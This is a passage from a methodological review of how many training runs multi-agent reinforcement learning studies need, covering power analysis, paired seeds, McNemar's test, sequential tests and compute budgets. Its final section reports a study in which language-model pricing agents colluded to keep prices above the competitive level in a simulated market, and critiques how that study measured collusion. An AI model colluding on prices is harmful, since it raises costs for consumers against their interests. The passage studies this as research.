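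Using 9,120 runs to settle on 100 runs per condition makes sense if each run takes little compute and many more conditions will be tested. Hamis and colleagues then used 100 runs at each of 25 parameter settings and at each of 100 further combinations of settings. For neural networks, 9,120 training runs will rarely be feasible. When they are, pooling them all gives a frequency with a standard error of at most about half a percentage point, which is much more precise than an estimate from any set of 100.

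### When the repeated part is not the uncertain part

All these calculations assume that each run redraws everything that could change the result. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran 500 evolutionary simulations in each of 48 conditions, but generated the competing strategies only once. For each combination of language model and prompt, the model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies played each other in 20 tournaments, and then a population of 12 agents evolved, with more successful attitudes spreading, until all had the same attitude.

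With 500 evolutions, the standard error of each frequency is at most 2.2 percentage points, which is still too large to settle some comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt and equal numbers of each attitude at the start, 2% of evolutions ended all-aggressive, 49% all-cooperative and 49% all-neutral. Neutral led by 4 evolutions out of 500, but the standard error of that lead is about 22 evolutions, so the result is effectively a tie, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges. It is still one of the two exceptions to the main finding that cooperation was the most common ending in 10 of 12 combinations.

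Running more evolutions can reduce this kind of uncertainty. In earlier results with 100 evolutions per condition, adding random errors to the moves seemed to make one model's populations more cooperative. With 500, cooperation fell by 6 points instead, and Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the earlier result to sampling noise. That is plausible, but the newer runs also used corrected strategy libraries, which may explain part of the change.

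The strategies are a separate source of uncertainty, because the same model would write a different set of 75 if asked again, and its populations might evolve differently. Zúñiga Bolívar did not generate alternative sets and explicitly limits the conclusions to the ones tested. Running more evolutions per set reduces only part of the error, just as running more evaluation episodes per training run does. Suppose the true cooperation frequency averages about 50% across sets, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. One set with 500 evolutions then has a standard error of 8.3 points, and 50,000 evolutions would only lower it to 8.0. Ten sets with 50 evolutions each, still 500 in total, would lower it to 3.4 points.

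The evolutionary step doesn't strictly need random simulation. Twelve agents with three possible attitudes can form only 91 different populations, so a computer could in principle calculate the exact probability of each ending. This would be equivalent to running infinitely many evolutions, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the strategies.

Studies of trained agents can have the same problem. Researchers might train five populations, measure how well each does against the others, and use the payoff table to simulate replicator dynamics from 100,000 starting points. This would give precise basin sizes for that table, but the table comes from only five training runs, and another five could produce a different table with different basins.

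## How many runs it takes to compare two conditions

The difference between two measured outcome frequencies includes the sampling error of both. With 100 runs per condition and frequencies near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 7. Published advice on how many runs a comparison needs ranges from about ten to more than a thousand, mainly because researchers hope to detect differences of different sizes.

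### A significant difference between an algorithm and itself

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. As in the experiment of Henderson and colleagues, both sets came from the same algorithm, here DDPG, so any significant difference between them would be a *false positive*. Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume both sets are equally spread out, still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference in return went from 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero.

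A test at the 5% significance level is supposed to give false positives in 5% of comparisons where there is no real difference. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference that does exist. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter level reduces false positives but also reduces power. Power also depends on the *effect size*, which is the difference between the two true means divided by the typical standard deviation of the runs:

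$$\epsilon = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}.$$

For 80% power at the 5% level, each condition needs about $16/\epsilon^2$ runs, so halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs.

Colas and colleagues recommend making a few pilot runs to estimate the standard deviations, calculating the number of runs from them, and only then running the real test. They tried this on two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. Five pilot runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. If the true difference was as large as in the pilot, five runs had a 51% chance of missing it, and ten runs had a 19% chance. With ten runs of each version, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the reported p-value was 0.0037. (The published averages and standard deviations give about 0.01, which leads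 to the same conclusion.)

A standard deviation estimated from a five-run pilot is too low on average, and it can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, an error of that size cuts the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. The difference seen in a pilot is even less reliable, especially if researchers continue only when it looks promising, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter.

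Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried six statistical tests on simulated scores and on real runs of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, with 192 runs of each. The table gives the power of Welch's test when the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. The last column gives the standard calculation for a t-test.

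| Effect size | 5 runs per condition | 10 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 64 |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | 17 |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | over 99% | 6 |

SAC and TD3 differed by 0.93 standard deviations, and tests of the mean needed 10 to 15 runs of each to detect this.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test for comparing two conditions. Its false-positive rate reached about 10% in some lopsided cases, so they suggest a stricter level, such as 1%, when in doubt. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per condition. A few runs usually understate the true spread, so the test gives many false positives and looks more powerful than it is. With two runs per condition and an effect size of 0.5, it detected a difference in 30% of simulated studies, while Welch's test did so in 2%. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares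 ranks and is often used when scores aren't bell-shaped, did badly when the two conditions had differently shaped distributions. When only one distribution was lopsided, its false positives became more frequent as runs were added.

They also simulated scores that fall into two clusters, but the effect shifted both clusters equally. A condition that changes how often agents cooperate typically leaves the clusters in place and moves runs from one to the other. In the Stag Hunt, a rise in the stag frequency from 25% to 35% raises the mean payoff only from 3.25 to 3.35. This is an effect size of 0.22, so detecting it takes roughly 330 runs per condition. Ten or twenty runs are enough to compare two algorithms whose scores barely overlap, but not to detect a moderate change in an outcome frequency.

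### Why ranking algorithms can take a thousand runs

*Position*, the 2024 paper on the limits of benchmarking, bases its estimate of hundreds to thousands of runs on tests of eight standard algorithms in 14 classic environments. It ran each combination about 334,000 times, for a total of more than 37 million runs. It treated these results as the truth, then drew 1,000 smaller datasets from them at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, to see what an ordinary study would have concluded.

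With most weightings of the environments, the bootstrap intervals failed too often with fewer than 50 to 100 runs per combination. One weighting gave valid intervals with far fewer runs, but only because those intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. With 100 runs and equal weights, the average interval was still 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

These numbers are consistent with those of Colas and colleagues because the two studies made very different comparisons. SAC and TD3 are almost one standard deviation apart. The top algorithms in a ranking can be much closer, and detecting an effect size of 0.1 requires about 1,600 runs of each algorithm. When *Position* kept only three algorithms with well-separated scores, the best one was much easier to identify than it was among the top three.

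Aggregating scores across environments adds more uncertainty. *Position* expresses each score relative to the other algorithms' average scores, which must also be estimated. One version also chooses the environments' weights by solving a game, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favour it. This widened the average interval at 100 runs from 0.150 to 0.183. A study of outcome frequencies in one environment doesn't have this added uncertainty.

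Making *multiple comparisons* raises the chance of a false positive. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs. If none of them differed and the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 76%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. Keeping 80% power for each comparison then takes about 1.5 times as many runs as it would without the correction when there are six comparisons, and twice as many when there are 28. *Position* applies a similar correction for all 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, which makes its intervals about 1.8 times as wide as uncorrected ones.

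Its researchers also count two algorithms as different only if their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. If both estimates have standard error $s$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are $3.92s$ apart, but the difference is significant in a direct test once they are $2.77s$ apart.

*Position* doesn't recommend a thousand runs for every study. It argues that experiments on how an algorithm works are often a better use of computing time than benchmarks, which can show which algorithm scored higher but not why. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. In one example of such an experiment, the researchers gave agents different ways of exploring a small maze and measured how close their value estimates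 came to the best possible ones across all states. With 100 runs per method, they found that starting episodes in rarely visited places improves behaviour over much more of the maze. If only one run is possible, they suggest pausing it, briefly changing the exploration method, measuring the effect and then restoring the saved state.

Experiments on mechanisms still need enough runs to support any claim about frequencies, but they let researchers measure a quantity that varies less between runs or look where the effect should be largest. In a population with two basins of attraction, the effect should be largest for starting points near the boundary between them.

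### Detecting a change in an outcome frequency

For two frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$ measured on separate seeds, the number of runs per condition that gives 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

| Frequency in the first condition | Frequency in the second | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,315 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
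| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 27% | 42% | 154 |
| 8% | 37% | 29 |
| 10% | 50% | 17 |

The formula is rough for the smallest numbers of runs, where Fisher's exact test is a safer way to analyse the results. It gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the outcomes were assigned at random to the two conditions. With ten runs per condition and no cooperative runs in one of them, four cooperative runs in the other give p = 0.09, and five give p = 0.03. A benchmark-sized study can therefore detect only drastic changes in how often an outcome occurs.

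### One hundred seeds in two games

Shcherbinin and colleagues tested whether a different learning rule, Meta-MAPG, makes cooperation more frequent. Ordinary policy gradient treats the other agents as fixed while an agent updates. Meta-MAPG adds two corrections, one for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning and one for how it affects its peers' later learning. They trained agents with neither correction, with each one alone and with both, using the same 100 seeds for all four methods. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation, with 95% Wilson intervals.

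| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19.3 to 36.4) | 8% (4.1 to 15.0) |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% (19.3 to 36.4) | 8% (4.1 to 15.0) |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% (32.8 to 51.8) | 32% (23.7 to 41.7) |
| Both corrections | 42% (32.8 to 51.8) | 37% (28.2 to 46.8) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between 8% and 37% is almost certainly not due to chance. In the Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues also describe the methods with the peer correction as separate from those without it, but the intervals overlap between 32.8% and 36.4%. This overlap doesn't rule out a significant difference, and a test that treats the two sets of 100 runs as independent gives p = 0.03.

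This is still fairly weak evidence. If the true frequencies were 27% and 42%, a study with 100 separate seeds per condition would detect the difference only 62% of the time. Four methods also allow six comparisons in each game, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 0.008. However, the comparison between peer-aware and other methods follows from the theory, so one could reasonably treat it as a single planned test. The matching 42% for the peer-only method comes from the same 100 seeds, so it isn't a second confirmation.

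A smaller experiment with 80 seeds tested switching the correction off after a while. The cooperation rate was 31.25% with ordinary policy gradient, 41.25% with a permanent correction and 42.5% with a temporary one. Shcherbinin and colleagues conclude that switching the correction off doesn't reduce cooperation. The rate with the temporary correction is higher by one run, but if the seeds are unpaired, the 95% interval for the difference is about −14 to +17 percentage points, which is compatible with no reduction and also with a considerable one.

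### Counting the seeds that changed

The 100 seeds contain more information than the two percentages do, because each seed has a result under both methods. *McNemar's test* uses only the seeds that ended differently. Suppose $b$ seeds cooperate only under the new method and $c$ only under the old one. If the method makes no difference to the frequency, each changed seed is equally likely to have moved in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

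$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Seeds that end the same way under both methods say nothing about the direction of the effect.

In the Stag Hunt, the totals of 27 and 42 show only that $b - c = 15$. If no seed lost cooperation, then exactly 15 seeds gained it, and p is $2 \times 0.5^{15}$, or about 0.00006. But many seeds could also have lost cooperation, as long as 15 more gained it. The last column of the table shows how many paired seeds a new study would need for 80% power if seeds changed at the same rates.

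| Seeds that lost cooperation | Seeds that gained it | McNemar's exact p | Paired seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.00006 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.004 | 85 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.02 | 120 |
| 16 | 31 | 0.04 | 162 |
| 27 | 42 | 0.09 | 239 |

The fourth row shows roughly what would happen if the results under the two methods were unrelated, and the number of paired seeds needed there is close to the 154 runs per condition needed with separate seeds. In the first row, 50 paired seeds (100 runs in total) are enough for a comparison that would take 308 unpaired runs.

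Shcherbinin and colleagues report only the totals, not $b$ and $c$, so readers can't tell which row applies. The closest evidence is a separate experiment that started the Stag Hunt from each point of a 21 × 21 grid. They counted a point as gained if most seeds cooperated under the new method but not under the old one, and as lost in the opposite case. Of the 441 points, 72 were gained and none were lost. The gained points lie along the boundary between the two basins, where a small change can switch the outcome. This makes the first row of the table the most plausible, although a majority vote at each point can hide individual seeds that moved in the other direction.

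The same game provides an example of testing a mechanism. If the peer correction works by pushing learning towards cooperation, a stronger push should help more, and cooperation did rise from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% with the strongest one. Larger steps could also explain the rise, but ordinary policy gradient with equally large steps reached only 27.2%, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. The correction pointed towards cooperation almost equally well at gained points and over the whole grid, so which starting points changed probably depended on how close they were to the boundary, not on the direction alone.

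The exact version of McNemar's test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that its false-positive rate is barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their examples, 21 children were tested before and after a transplant, and eight results changed, seven of them in the same direction. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The mid-p version is not guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, but it did so in all 9,595 situations they examined.

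### A mean that depends on one run

Shcherbinin and colleagues also trained neural networks on larger benchmarks, with 25 runs per method and again with shared seeds. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter, and neither can make soup alone. The peer-only method had the highest mean return in this layout, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for the standard algorithm, but the median return was zero for every method.

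One peer-only run reached 117 and contributed 4.68 of the 4.77 mean. The other 24 averaged about 0.1. With the standard algorithm, four runs reached the success threshold of 3, and the best scored 34.5. The peer-only method therefore has the higher mean, but the standard algorithm has more successful runs, four against one. Neither difference is convincing, because the difference in means is about a third of its standard error and Fisher's test on the success counts gives p = 0.35. If the true success rates were 16% and 4%, detecting the difference would take about 95 separate runs per condition. Shcherbinin and colleagues call this signal fragile and don't claim that their method is better here.

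### What shared seeds gain

McNemar's test applies to yes/no labels. For numerical scores, Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the same advantage. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations across seeds in the two conditions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two scores of the same seed. With $n$ paired seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

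$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

With separate seeds, the last term in the numerator disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, ten paired seeds give the same precision as 100 separate runs per condition. Pairing makes almost no difference when the correlation is zero, and is worse than using separate seeds when it is negative.

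Sharma measured these correlations in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government learns to set taxes while 100 households learn how much to work and save. One condition added a universal basic income, whose size the government also learned to set. Sharma ran each condition on the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals. Across the goals, the correlation between conditions was 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

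When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) by 0.039. With pairing, the 95% interval for the change is −0.052 to −0.027. Analysing the same 44 runs as unrelated widens it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. An interval as narrow as the paired one would take about 20 times as many runs without pairing. But when the government aimed only for output, where the correlation for inequality was lowest, even the paired interval included zero.

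Sharma suggests that tax regimes act as basins of attraction. Learning seems to end in one of a few regimes, largely determined by the seed, and adding a basic income then adjusts the policy within that regime without moving the economy to another. In support, Sharma found that a seed's results with and without the basic income typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds for economic output, and by 50% to 70% for wealth inequality. Seeds therefore matter a lot, but a smooth spread of outcomes in which each seed kept its position in both conditions would look the same, so these results don't show that separate regimes exist.

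If the explanation is right, pairing gives a very precise estimate of the effect on scores within each basin when every seed keeps its basin, but the outcome frequencies then don't change. They change only if some seeds switch basins, and that limits the correlation. With yes/no labels and frequencies of 27% and 42%, the correlation can't exceed 0.71, even if every seed that switches moves in the same direction. Researchers therefore can't use a correlation of 0.99 for an average score to plan a study that counts outcomes.

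### When training breaks the pairing

Two runs with the same seed start alike but can diverge. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) showed that even an extremely small change early in training reliably leads two otherwise identical neural network runs to different solutions. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues, but a study that compares two learning rules usually changes the rule from the first step, when the sensitivity is greatest.

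Pairing neural networks can still help, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The high correlations in TaxAI suggest that it does help, at least in that simulator. In their neural-network experiments, Shcherbinin and colleagues start all methods from the same weights and attribute any remaining difference at a given seed to the method, but part of that difference could come from chance divergence after the first update. An average over many seeds can still show an effect of the method, which a single seed can't.

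The way a program draws random numbers can also break the pairing. If one condition needs an extra random number at each step, every later draw from a shared generator shifts, and the two runs soon face different chance events. Separate generators for the initial weights, the environment and the agents' actions prevent this. Researchers could also train one population past the sensitive phase, copy it and continue each copy under a different condition. This should strengthen the correlation, but it measures the effect of a change made midway through training, which may differ considerably from that of a change made at the start.

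A pilot with shared seeds can show how much correlation remains between paired runs. A paired analysis is valid whatever the correlation is, so shared seeds are a sensible default unless there is reason to expect a negative correlation. Runs with shared seeds need a paired analysis because treating them as independent loses the extra precision when the correlation is positive and gives too many false positives when it is negative.

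### Adding runs until the result is significant

Training runs often finish a few at a time, so researchers may test after five per condition and add five more if the result isn't significant. This invalidates an ordinary significance test because each test is another chance for a false positive. If scores are normally distributed and the conditions don't differ, testing at the 5% level five times at equal intervals gives a false positive in about 14% of studies. Testing ten times raises this to 19%, and testing indefinitely would eventually give a false positive in every study.

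*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) points out that extending an experiment even once after a failed test counts as p-hacking. The procedure of Colas and colleagues has the same problem if the final test includes the pilot runs, because the number of runs added depends partly on the pilot's result.

A *sequential test* allows such looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents one for training runs. The researcher fixes the number of runs per condition in each batch, $N$, and the maximum number of batches, $K$. After each batch, AdaStop calculates the difference between the two conditions' total scores so far. It then shuffles the condition labels within each batch, usually about 10,000 times, to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the overall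 false-positive rate is 5%, each batch may add at most $5\%/K$ to it. Shuffles that would have stopped the study at an earlier batch no longer count.

Suppose a study runs up to five batches of five runs per condition, and scores each run 1 for cooperation or 0 for conflict. The first ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. The first batch is allowed an error rate of 1%, and 1% of 126 is 1.26, so the study can stop only if no other division gives a difference as large as the observed one. This happens if all five runs cooperate in one condition and none in the other. If four cooperate in one and none in the other, six divisions, including the observed one, give a difference that large, so the study continues, even though an ordinary Fisher's test on the same ten runs gives p = 0.048.

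In a reanalysis of the SAC and TD3 data, AdaStop with five batches of four runs had 82% power and used 12 runs of each algorithm on average, while the ordinary tests needed 15 for about the same power. AdaStop saves the most runs when differences are large. When Mathieu and colleagues used it to compare four algorithms on five simulated robots, five runs were enough to separate SAC from the others on HalfCheetah, while pairs that it couldn't separate used all 30 runs. AdaStop classifies such pairs as equal, but this only means that 30 runs didn't reveal a difference. To detect 27% against 42%, an outcome study would still need to allow for at least 154 separate runs per condition, though it might stop sooner.

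Mathieu and colleagues advise choosing $N$ and $K$ so that the maximum number of runs is at least 30, partly because of a weakness in the method. AdaStop tests whether two conditions have the same distribution of scores, not just the same mean. In simulations where the means were equal but one condition's scores fell into two clusters, it reported a difference in up to 10% of cases when the clusters were the same size and up to 20% when one cluster had a tenth of the runs. This problem doesn't arise with yes/no labels, because two conditions with the same frequency have the same distribution. AdaStop also corrects for multiple comparisons, less conservatively than Bonferroni, but it doesn't take advantage of shared seeds.

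Other sequential tests may suit outcome studies too. Snyder and colleagues designed one for yes/no results in trials of trained robots, but the mathematics is the same if each trial is a separate training run. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. For comparisons of many conditions, *AnyRank* (2026) shifts the allowed error between pairs of policies as results come in, because a Bonferroni correction loses power as the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to turn any ordinary test into a sequential one. After each new result, the method calculates the chance that the planned test would end up significant if there were no real difference from then on, and stops once that chance is high enough.

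Early stopping is better for detecting a difference than for measuring it. Suppose cooperation occurs in 80% of runs in one condition and 20% in the other. In the example with batches of five, the first batch has an 11% chance of showing cooperation in all five runs of the first condition and none of the second. The study would then stop with an estimated difference of 100 percentage points, when the true difference is 60. Researchers who need to know the frequencies should continue to a number of runs fixed in advance, even after the test has found a difference.

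## Planning a study on a fixed budget and judging a published one

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a new reward changes how often a population of agents learns to cooperate. It has 400 GPU-hours. Training one population takes 2 GPU-hours, and one evaluation episode takes 0.01. The group has already done ten pilot runs with the old reward, which don't count toward the 400 GPU-hours. Six populations ended in cooperation, three in defection, and one had not settled.

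The pilot shows that cooperation and defection can both happen, but it hardly narrows down their frequencies. The 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 83% for cooperation and 11% to 60% for defection. The pilot is more useful for planning, because the group can use it to estimate the variances, settle the labelling rule and find bugs before the main study begins. The main study needs new seeds, since the pilot runs helped to shape the rule.

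### Spending the 400 GPU-hours

Training a run takes as much compute as 200 episodes. If the pilot suggests that scores vary as much between runs as among the episodes of one run, the formula for the best number of episodes per run gives $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. The group might choose 15, since a majority vote over an odd number of episodes can't end in a tie. Each run, including its episodes, then takes 2.15 GPU-hours, and the budget covers 186 runs, or 93 per condition.

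With 93 runs, the margin of error for a frequency near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way. The group should allow 12 points if all three classes are to be within their margins at once. If the old reward leads to cooperation in 60% of runs, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

That calculation assumes separate seeds. With 93 paired seeds, a fall of about 8 points could be enough if the new reward moves no seed into cooperation.

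Fifteen episodes may be too few to label a borderline population reliably. Playing another 100 episodes takes 1 GPU-hour, so the group could reserve a few GPU-hours for such cases.

Suppose 56 of the 93 populations cooperate under the old reward and 37 of 93 under the new one. With separate seeds, a fall this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.005), but its 95% interval is still 6 to 34 points. The group could say with some confidence that the new reward reduces cooperation, but not whether the effect is small or large. If the group had named another outcome in advance and no population reached it, that outcome's frequency could still be as high as 3% in each condition.

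### If training has to be longer

The unsettled pilot run suggests that training may be too short. Extending all ten pilot runs to four times their length takes 6 GPU-hours each, or 60 in total. The remaining budget covers 79 runs per condition, which widens the margin only from 10 to 11 points. That seems well worth it to avoid labelling every population too early. However, the check can only catch a common problem. Even if none of the nine settled runs changes class, as many as 28% of settled populations could still do so over the same period.

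If several of them do change, the group may have to train every population for four times as long. Each run then takes 8 GPU-hours, the best number of episodes rises to 28, and the budget covers only 48 runs.

| How the group spends 400 GPU-hours | Runs per condition | Margin for one frequency | Fall from 60% that it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 episodes per run | 93 | 10 points | to 40% |
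| Extended pilot, then 15 episodes per run | 79 | 11 points | to 38% |
| 320 episodes per run | 38 | 16 points | to 30% |
| Training four times longer, 28 episodes per run | 24 | 20 points | to 23% |

The third row uses the benchmark's default final evaluation, which would take more than 60% of the budget here because each episode uses a relatively large amount of compute. The fourth row shows a more serious problem. With 24 runs per condition, the study could detect only a very large effect. The group might do better to drop the comparison and put all 48 runs into one condition, which gives a margin of 14 points. It could also look for a smaller environment that raises the same question.

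### What one, three, five or ten runs can show

Many groups can't afford even 24 runs. One run can prove that an outcome is possible, but even ten leave wide uncertainty about how common it is and can't rule out other outcomes.

| Runs (per condition, in the last column) | If all cooperate, lowest cooperation frequency still plausible | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 25% of runs | Smallest possible p-value when comparing two conditions |
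|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% | 1 |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 55% | 24% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 74% | 6% | 0.00001 |

The second column gives one-sided 95% limits, and the last column uses Fisher's exact test. With three runs per condition, even a perfect split (three cooperative runs against none) doesn't reach the 5% level. If all ten of ten runs reach the same outcome, that is good evidence that the outcome is usual, but it is still compatible with one run in four ending differently.

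Small samples can also give misleading averages. In the environment of *Coopetition-Gym v1* where returns seemed to form two clusters, four algorithms had mean returns 59% to 93% lower in a ten-seed extension than in the original seven-seed study.

Patterson and colleagues list averaging over only three or five runs among the common errors in the field. They allow an exception when the agent and the environment are both deterministic, which rules out agents that learn by exploring at random.

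### The case for few runs

The best argument for allowing studies with few runs is that a strict minimum would shut out many researchers. The main experiments in *Coopetition-Gym v1* covered 16 algorithms, 20 environments and three reward settings with seven seeds each, and cost $10,500 in rented computing. With 93 seeds each, the same design would cost around $140,000. One algorithm was so slow in a six-agent environment that a single run of a million steps would have taken about 90 hours.

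Richer environments have the same problem. Hawili and colleagues report that their baselines train at about a million game steps per minute on one high-end graphics card, and that the strongest needed 250 million steps to beat the scripted opponents reliably. That is about four hours per run, so 186 runs would occupy the card for a month. Singh and colleagues make a similar complaint about the second version of the StarCraft challenge, which runs a full video game in the background. If wealthy laboratories were the only ones able to publish on such environments, fewer people could check their results.

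Patterson and colleagues reply that a laboratory that can afford only one rat does different research instead of publishing a one-rat experiment. For claims about frequencies, they are right, because five runs are no more informative when the budget is tight. But this would be too strict as a general rule. They themselves see a role for demonstrations, which show what a system can do, and one or two runs may be enough for those, as long as researchers don't present them as estimates of how often an outcome occurs.

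Limited computing power is also a weaker reason for doing few runs than it used to be. For some questions, a very small environment is enough. The 172 training runs in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* took about 45 minutes on one processor core, at 15 seconds each. The researchers also regenerated every trained table from its seed on a second machine and got exactly the same statistics. However, a result from a tiny environment may not carry over to a larger one, so the answer is precise but applies to a narrower question.

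### Training many seeds at once

Parallel simulators can make larger environments practical too. Traditional reinforcement learning runs the environment on ordinary processors and the neural network on a graphics card, and loses time moving data between them. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) runs both on the graphics card using JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics cards and can apply one program to many inputs at once. If the program is a complete training run and the inputs are seeds, a single card trains many populations in parallel.

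Rutherford and colleagues trained QMIX on a simple task where agents spread out over landmarks. With their own library, one run took about 130 seconds and 1,024 runs took 198 seconds, so the other 1,023 added only about a minute. A single run with an older library, PyMARL, took an hour and ten minutes.

That is close to the best case. The speed-up for a single run was about 14 times on simple tasks of this kind and up to 31 times on a StarCraft-like game, but training on the card game Hanabi still took seven and a half hours per run. Algorithms that store a lot of past experience gain less. Because of memory limits, Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and some StarCraft-like maps out of their main comparison of algorithms. Their StarCraft-like game also has different rules of motion and different opponents from the original, so an outcome frequency measured in one may not hold in the other.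 Faster runs don't guarantee that researchers will do many of them, and the main comparison has only ten seeds per task.

SocialJax, the suite of social dilemmas by Guo and colleagues, is more relevant to cooperation and conflict. With one graphics card and 14 processor cores, a billion steps of its simplest kind of environment took less than three hours. In an older suite, Melting Pot 2.0, the same number of steps took about 150 hours with one established library and 1,300 with another. A budget of 400 hours would therefore allow at least 130 runs of that length in SocialJax, compared with two using the faster of those libraries. The speedup comes entirely from running many copies of the environment in parallel. A single copy runs about six times slower than the original, but 4,096 copies together run almost 300 times faster.

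Researchers can also share their completed runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) is a public collection of more than 25,000 training runs, which took over eight years of computing time in total. Anyone can download them or add new ones. With the full learning curves, another group could apply a different labelling rule or read the score at a different step without training anything. Groups could also pool their seeds, provided they use the same code, settings and training length. Patterson and colleagues warn against borrowing results without checking that the implementation is sound and that its performance is typical.

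### Reading a small study of costly agents

Some agents take a long time to run whatever the simulator. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, let language models set prices in a simulated market. In each period, a model reads up to 100 periods of market history and its previous plan, then sets a price. Its weights don't change, so a run means one complete game played from an empty history. A full game of 1,000 periods takes 48 to 72 hours. Keppo and colleagues played ten games in each of ten conditions, which took 2,235 hours in total.

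A game stopped and counted as converged once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 periods in a row. In one pair of conditions, the rival was a Q-learning seller that had already trained against another Q-learner and either kept its policy frozen or continued to learn. The competitive price was about 1.47.

| The two sellers | Converged within 1,000 periods | Average price | Above the competitive price |
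|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models | Yes | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted language models | Yes | 1.47 | 0% |
| Language models with unequal access to price data | Yes | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | No | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learner | No | 1.58 | 8% |

All ten games between patient language models converged, and none of the ten against either kind of Q-learner did. A difference that large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The results also show that these language models collude at least 74% of the time under these exact conditions. Ten runs are more than enough to estimate the average price too, because prices barely differed between games in the same condition. For patient pairs, the mean was 1.80 and the standard deviation was 0.027.

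Keppo and colleagues also conclude that mixing the two kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely. Ten runs are too few to show this, because convergence could still occur in up to 26% of games against each kind of Q-learner. Running more games might not be the best remedy, however, because the larger problems are in how the study measures collusion.

Convergence only means that prices are close together. The short-sighted pair converged at the competitive price, so a converged game isn't necessarily collusive. Sellers can also keep prices high without converging. The adaptive Q-learner's games ended 8% above the competitive price, slightly higher than the games with unequal data, yet the summary table lists the strength of collusion as low for the adaptive Q-learner and medium for the games with unequal data.

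The rule also makes it hard for a Q-learner to converge. A frozen Q-learner may jump indefinitely between prices more than 5% apart, even if all of them are high. An adaptive one tries random prices with probability $e^{-0.004t}$ in period $t$. If $t$ restarted at zero for each new game, it would make about two random choices in the last 100 periods, with about a 10% chance of making none. Some of the failures to converge may therefore come from the rule rather than from a breakdown of cooperation.

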